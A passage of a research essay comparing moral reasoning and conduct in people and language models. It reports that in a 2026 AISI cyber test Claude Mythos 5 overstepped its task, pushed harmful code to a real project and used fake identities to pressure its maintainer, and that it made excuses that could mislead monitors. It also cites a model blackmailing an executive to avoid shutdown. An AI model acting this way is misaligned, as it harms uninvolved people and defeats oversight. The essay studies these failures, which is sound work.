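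The two groups also solved the tasks differently. The researchers disabled the second layer's attention block, which passes information between positions in the text. In the first group, accuracy at copying the first symbol fell to 2 percent, but accuracy at copying the last stayed at 99 percent. In the successful networks of the second group, both fell to about half or less. Networks that had started with mostly one task used more separate machinery for the two tasks. When the researchers trained them to refuse one task, they were also much less likely to refuse the other by mistake.

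In a second experiment, networks learned an invented language whose rules required, for example, that anyone called Bob be a builder. The share of training sentences that broke the rules either rose from 5 to 80 percent or stayed at 40 percent, so the total was about the same. All the networks were then trained in a final round on correct sentences only, and afterwards they almost never broke a rule in sentences they produced freely. But the order of the earlier training still had an effect. When prompts specifically called for a rule, networks trained on the constant share were more likely to break it than those trained on the rising share.

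This is some support for people who distrust a model because of its past, since two networks can sound alike and still differ inside because of the order in which they learned. But it doesn't support Kohlberg's particular order. The first experiment worked just as well when the networks started with the other copying task. What helped was having mostly one task first, and it didn't matter which. (The uneven start also gave the networks more practice at one task overall, so that experiment did not vary order alone.)

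To test whether Kohlberg's order matters, researchers could train small models on the same moral texts in different orders:

| Training | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Reasons of punishment and exchange first, then social order, then principles | Kohlberg's order |
| The same texts in reverse | Whether any order by stage does as well |
| The same texts grouped by topic, such as promises, property and medicine | Whether it helps just to learn one thing at a time |
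| The same texts shuffled | How models learn now |
| Only principled texts, in the same total amount | Whether a model needs the lower stages at all |

Every model would finish with the same short mixed round, so that none gained an advantage from what it saw last. The researchers would need to train each version many times. In the copying experiment, 22 percent of the networks with an even mix succeeded, so someone who trained one network of each kind would have had about a one in five chance of seeing no difference. The researchers should compare the models on unfamiliar altered cases rather than stage scores, because Endo's results show how easily training can raise stage scores. They could also test whether removing a direction such as care stops a model from responding to the facts that direction is supposed to represent.

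Other moral text could spoil the experiment, because ordinary pretraining text contains moral reasons from every stage. OLMo-2 1B represented morally loaded words within 1,000 training steps. The researchers would have to filter moral text out of the rest of the training data or start from a model saved very early in training.

Kohlberg would also have objected that reading about the stages in order isn't the same as discovering each one's faults. One version of the training should therefore keep a model at each level until it can handle ordinary cases, then give it cases where that level's reasons conflict. Otherwise a defender of the stages could dismiss a negative result.

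If the staged models handled new cases better than both the reversed and the topic-by-topic ones, the way models learn now would be a handicap. If the models trained only on principled texts matched the staged ones, and did well enough to count as competent, then at least one kind of learner could reach moral competence without the lower stages. If all of them failed the altered cases, the experiment would show only that small models handle moral cases poorly.

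## Whether mature explanations predict conduct

Training on good reasons improved Claude's conduct in Anthropic's fictional scenarios, but that doesn't show that a model that gives good reasons will generally behave well. People can explain well why an act is wrong and then do it. Psychologists have measured for decades how closely people's moral reasoning correlates with their conduct, and it would be unfair to call models mimics because their conduct matches their words no more closely than people's does.

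### How strong the link is in people

Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) reviewed about 75 studies that compared people's moral reasoning with their conduct. Roughly three quarters reported some link between better reasoning and better conduct. The evidence was clearest for delinquency, where young offenders tended to reason at lower stages than others their age, and weaker for honesty and for helping others. Blasi found little support for the expectation that postconventional reasoners resist social pressure better than other people when they have to act. That is awkward for the theory, because resisting pressure is much of what we expect from a person with principles.

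Results for the DIT are similar. Rest and colleagues cite a review in which DIT scores were significantly linked to 32 of 47 measures of behaviour, where chance alone would produce two or three. But a significant link can be weak, because large studies can detect small correlations. If each measure came from a study of 80 people (an invented number), a true correlation of about 0.27 would reach significance 32 times out of 47. With 50 people per study, the correlation would need to be about 0.34, and with 200 only 0.17. Reviewers of this research usually put the typical correlation at around 0.3.

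With a correlation of 0.3, someone in the top half for moral reasoning has about a 60 percent chance of also being in the top half for conduct, compared with 50 percent by chance. The true correlation may be weaker, because journals prefer to publish significant results, or stronger, because a single act is a poor measure of how a person behaves. Either way, a mature explanation does help predict how someone will act, but only weakly.

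James Rest did not expect moral judgment alone to predict conduct closely, because he thought it was only one of four things that acting well requires. A person must also notice that the situation raises a moral issue, put the moral option ahead of other goals, and persist until they have carried it out.

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) showed how easily the others can be absent. Seminary students were sent across a campus to give a short talk, and some were assigned to speak about the Good Samaritan, who stopped to help an injured stranger. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Help was offered by 63 percent of the students with time to spare, but only 10 percent of those who believed they were late. The subject of the talk made no significant difference.

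### Ethics professors

Ethics professors explain moral judgments for a living, so if skill at explanation improved conduct, it ought to show in them. The American philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields about their opinions and their conduct. Some of the largest differences of opinion were about eating the meat of mammals:

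| Group | Rated regularly eating it as bad | Ate it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other fields | 19% | 45% |

Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only 8 points less likely to eat it, a difference that could be due to chance. Ethicists also did no better on most of the other measures. For example, ethicists, other philosophers and professors outside philosophy all answered about 60 percent of emails that seemed to come from students but were sent by the researchers.

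Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries in 2019, with 417 professors. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, though this time those who condemned meat more reported eating less of it.

These studies compare ethicists with other highly educated people, who would probably also score well on the DIT, so they do not show whether moral reasoning improves conduct across the whole population. They are evidence against the idea that skill at moral explanation keeps improving conduct once it exceeds that of an ordinary professor, and language models now score in that range.

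### A cyber test in July 2026

Models have begun to act as well as talk. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well models could break into simulated computer networks, including Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to get in by the permitted methods and turned to a real software project whose owners had no connection to the test. It submitted harmful code and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

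The conditions were unusually permissive, since AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the usual cyber safeguards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that some tasks also contained mistakes, because their instructions prohibited using the network that the solution required. Even so, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in only nine of 43 runs.

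According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour in the worst run "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not seen such manipulation of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. But it judged the overreach somewhat milder than in another recent incident, because the model had first tried to stay within the rules.

### What the model answered when asked

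*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used the worst run to compare what models say with what they do. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and removed words such as "persona" that wrongly suggested the maintainer was fictional. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet.

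They replayed the task from each version of the summary. In some replays, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the results so that nothing reached the real internet. In others, they stopped the task and asked the model about the maintainer.

Mythos 5's answers improved as the evidence increased. After about four clarifications, most of its answers were that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Its conduct did not change, and it continued the attack in all 25 replays even with all 16 clarifications.

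Five of the six other models in the main comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question, though. Asking about harm to a real person partly implies that there is one. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but was slight at most in the others.

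A model that says an attack is harmful and then carries it out 25 times out of 25 looks much worse than the ethics professors, but the two are hard to compare. Every replay started from a run in which a model had already gone badly wrong, so the result doesn't show how often models act this way in general. The human studies also measured something different, whether people who reason better than others also behave better. Nobody has scored enough models on both reasoning and behavior to calculate that correlation properly, although the nine models that defended their verdicts in argument and also worked in simulated jobs showed no sign of one.

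### Facts, rules and excuses

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which they find concerning. The prohibition did stop it in the other 22, though, which 16 facts about a human victim had never done.

By contrast, preschoolers call hitting wrong even if the teacher allows it, though they still hit one another. A model that talks about people's rights but stops mainly when something forbids it would be acting more like a person at Stage 1 or Stage 4 than at Stage 5. The prohibition may also have worked by removing doubt about whether the harm was real. Researchers could check by forbidding the attack for a trivial reason, such as another team using the same route. If that stopped Mythos 5 just as often, the harm would have had little effect on its decision to stop.

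Mythos 5 also often insisted, with poor arguments, that the maintainer was simulated. It took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which is common among programmers, as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of clearly invalid argument from the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 used them more than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that it comes from training that rewards models for completing tasks, but they don't know enough about Mythos 5's training to confirm it.

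In one of these arguments, Mythos 5 reasoned that a responsible exercise would never require attacking an uninvolved stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. The premise is a good moral norm, but the model used it to decide what was true about the maintainer instead of what to do. A rater who scored the premise alone might put it at a high stage, although in context it served as an excuse.

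An explanation that contains such excuses is a worse guide to conduct than no explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the software Anthropic uses to monitor its models' work would probably have missed Mythos 5's misconduct in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made the actions look legitimate.

### Before and after the attack begins

Anthropic also replayed the run from several points. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays that started early. When the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, it began the attack in 13 percent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of momentum.

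Timing may partly explain why Anthropic saw a drop from 83 to 13 percent while AISI found that evidence about the victim made no difference. AISI's replays began after Mythos 5 had prepared the harmful code, and Anthropic's late edits also did almost nothing. The kind of edit may also matter, since AISI added facts to a summary, whereas Anthropic's early edit put a worry into the model's own train of thought. Language models tend to continue a text consistently, so a model that reads misgivings in its own reasoning may then act like someone who has them. Inserting the same fact and the same worry both early and late would show how much of the difference comes from timing.

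### Good conduct for different reasons

AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to find out whether the incident was isolated. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its private reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
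| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

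Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked. If their reasoning is faithful, Opus 5.5 held back mostly because the attack would have been wrong or out of bounds, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it saw no way to succeed. GPT-5.5's restraint would then be moral performance without competence, and would probably break down as models become more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why OpenAI's later models attacked more often. So a model's reasons can sometimes predict its future conduct better than its past conduct does, at least when it gives them while working rather than to an examiner.

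Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better. In Anthropic's replays of the incident, newer models began the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time. XenoSpectrum notes that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized a test. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, and the newer Claude models raised it far more often.

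AISI's caution is reasonable, given an earlier blackmail experiment. *Agentic Misalignment* (Aengus Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude Opus 4 an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model did so in 55.1 percent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it stated that it was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89 percent of its runs, it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have thought nobody could get hurt.

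### Three explanations of the gap

A gap between words and conduct, like the mismatches between justification and choice that Kasat and colleagues report, could mean that the model has no moral commitment and has only learned what people say about harm. Several observations favour this. Mythos 5's attack rate stayed flat as the evidence of a real victim increased, and when it did hold back in the 100 scenarios, it did so mostly because of practical obstacles. Even the models that stopped attacking in AISI's replays typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place, whereas a person who had just realized what they were doing would probably withdraw the code or warn somebody.

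But a note about harm cut the rate at which Mythos 5 began the attack from 83 to 13 percent, which should not have happened if the model had no commitment of any kind. The note may only have prompted it to play a more scrupulous character, but even then the thought of harm affected what it did as well as what it said.

A second possibility is that the model has a commitment but the task outweighs it. The one-sided excuses fit this, since people also make excuses mainly for things they half know to be wrong. So does the fact that models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of the replays in which they attacked, depending on the model. But a commitment with some weight should occasionally prevent an attack, and in AISI's replays, which began with the harmful code already prepared, even 16 clarifications never stopped Mythos 5. Perhaps finishing the task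 weighed far more. Researchers could test this by making the task trivial or by replacing the hobbyist's project with a hospital's. If the attack rate fell steadily as the harm grew and the task mattered less, the model would be weighing one against the other.

The model may also fail to recognize a moral question. In the remaining 43 to 89 percent of attacks, its reasoning never mentioned harm to real people or systems. This mistake is easy to make in cybersecurity exercises, where the task is to attack and the people are usually invented. In the separate incidents that Anthropic investigated in September, Claude had better grounds for the mistake, since its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI was unsure when the agent in its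 own test had understood that it was acting in the real world.

Mythos 5 may have the same problem as Aristotle's man who knows that dry food is good for people but doesn't attend to the fact that the food in front of him is dry. On this account, asking the model about harm supplies the missing thought, so it answers correctly and then returns to a task in which the thought plays no part. This explains why the attack began better than why it continued, because once it was under way, pointing out that the developers were real hardly ever helped. One could test this by asking the model whether the attack would hurt a real person, leaving its answer in the record and letting it carry on. If it stopped, inattention probably caused the attack. If it wrote that a real person would suffer and attacked on the next turn, inattention would be a very unlikely explanation.

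Darley and Batson had to choose between similar explanations for why hurried seminarians did not stop to help a man. Some seemed not to realize he needed help until they thought about it afterwards. Others noticed, but felt obliged to reach the person waiting for them. A mixture of explanations also fits the evidence best for Mythos 5. Early on it often failed to consider the harm, and later it considered it but found reasons to dismiss it.

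People who went through every stage of childhood still show weakness of will, and nobody concludes that a professor whose dinner contradicts her lectures never understood them. A gap between a model's explanations and its conduct therefore doesn't by itself prove mimicry. Proving that would take evidence that moral considerations have no effect on the model's conduct even when nothing competes with them. Weak-willed people also keep most of their commitments most of the time, so researchers need to know how often a model could have done harm, had something to gain from it, and held back because of the harm. Mythos 5 left outsiders alone in 34 of its 43 runs in the original test, but it is unknown in how many of those it held back for that reason and in how many it simply found no way to attack.
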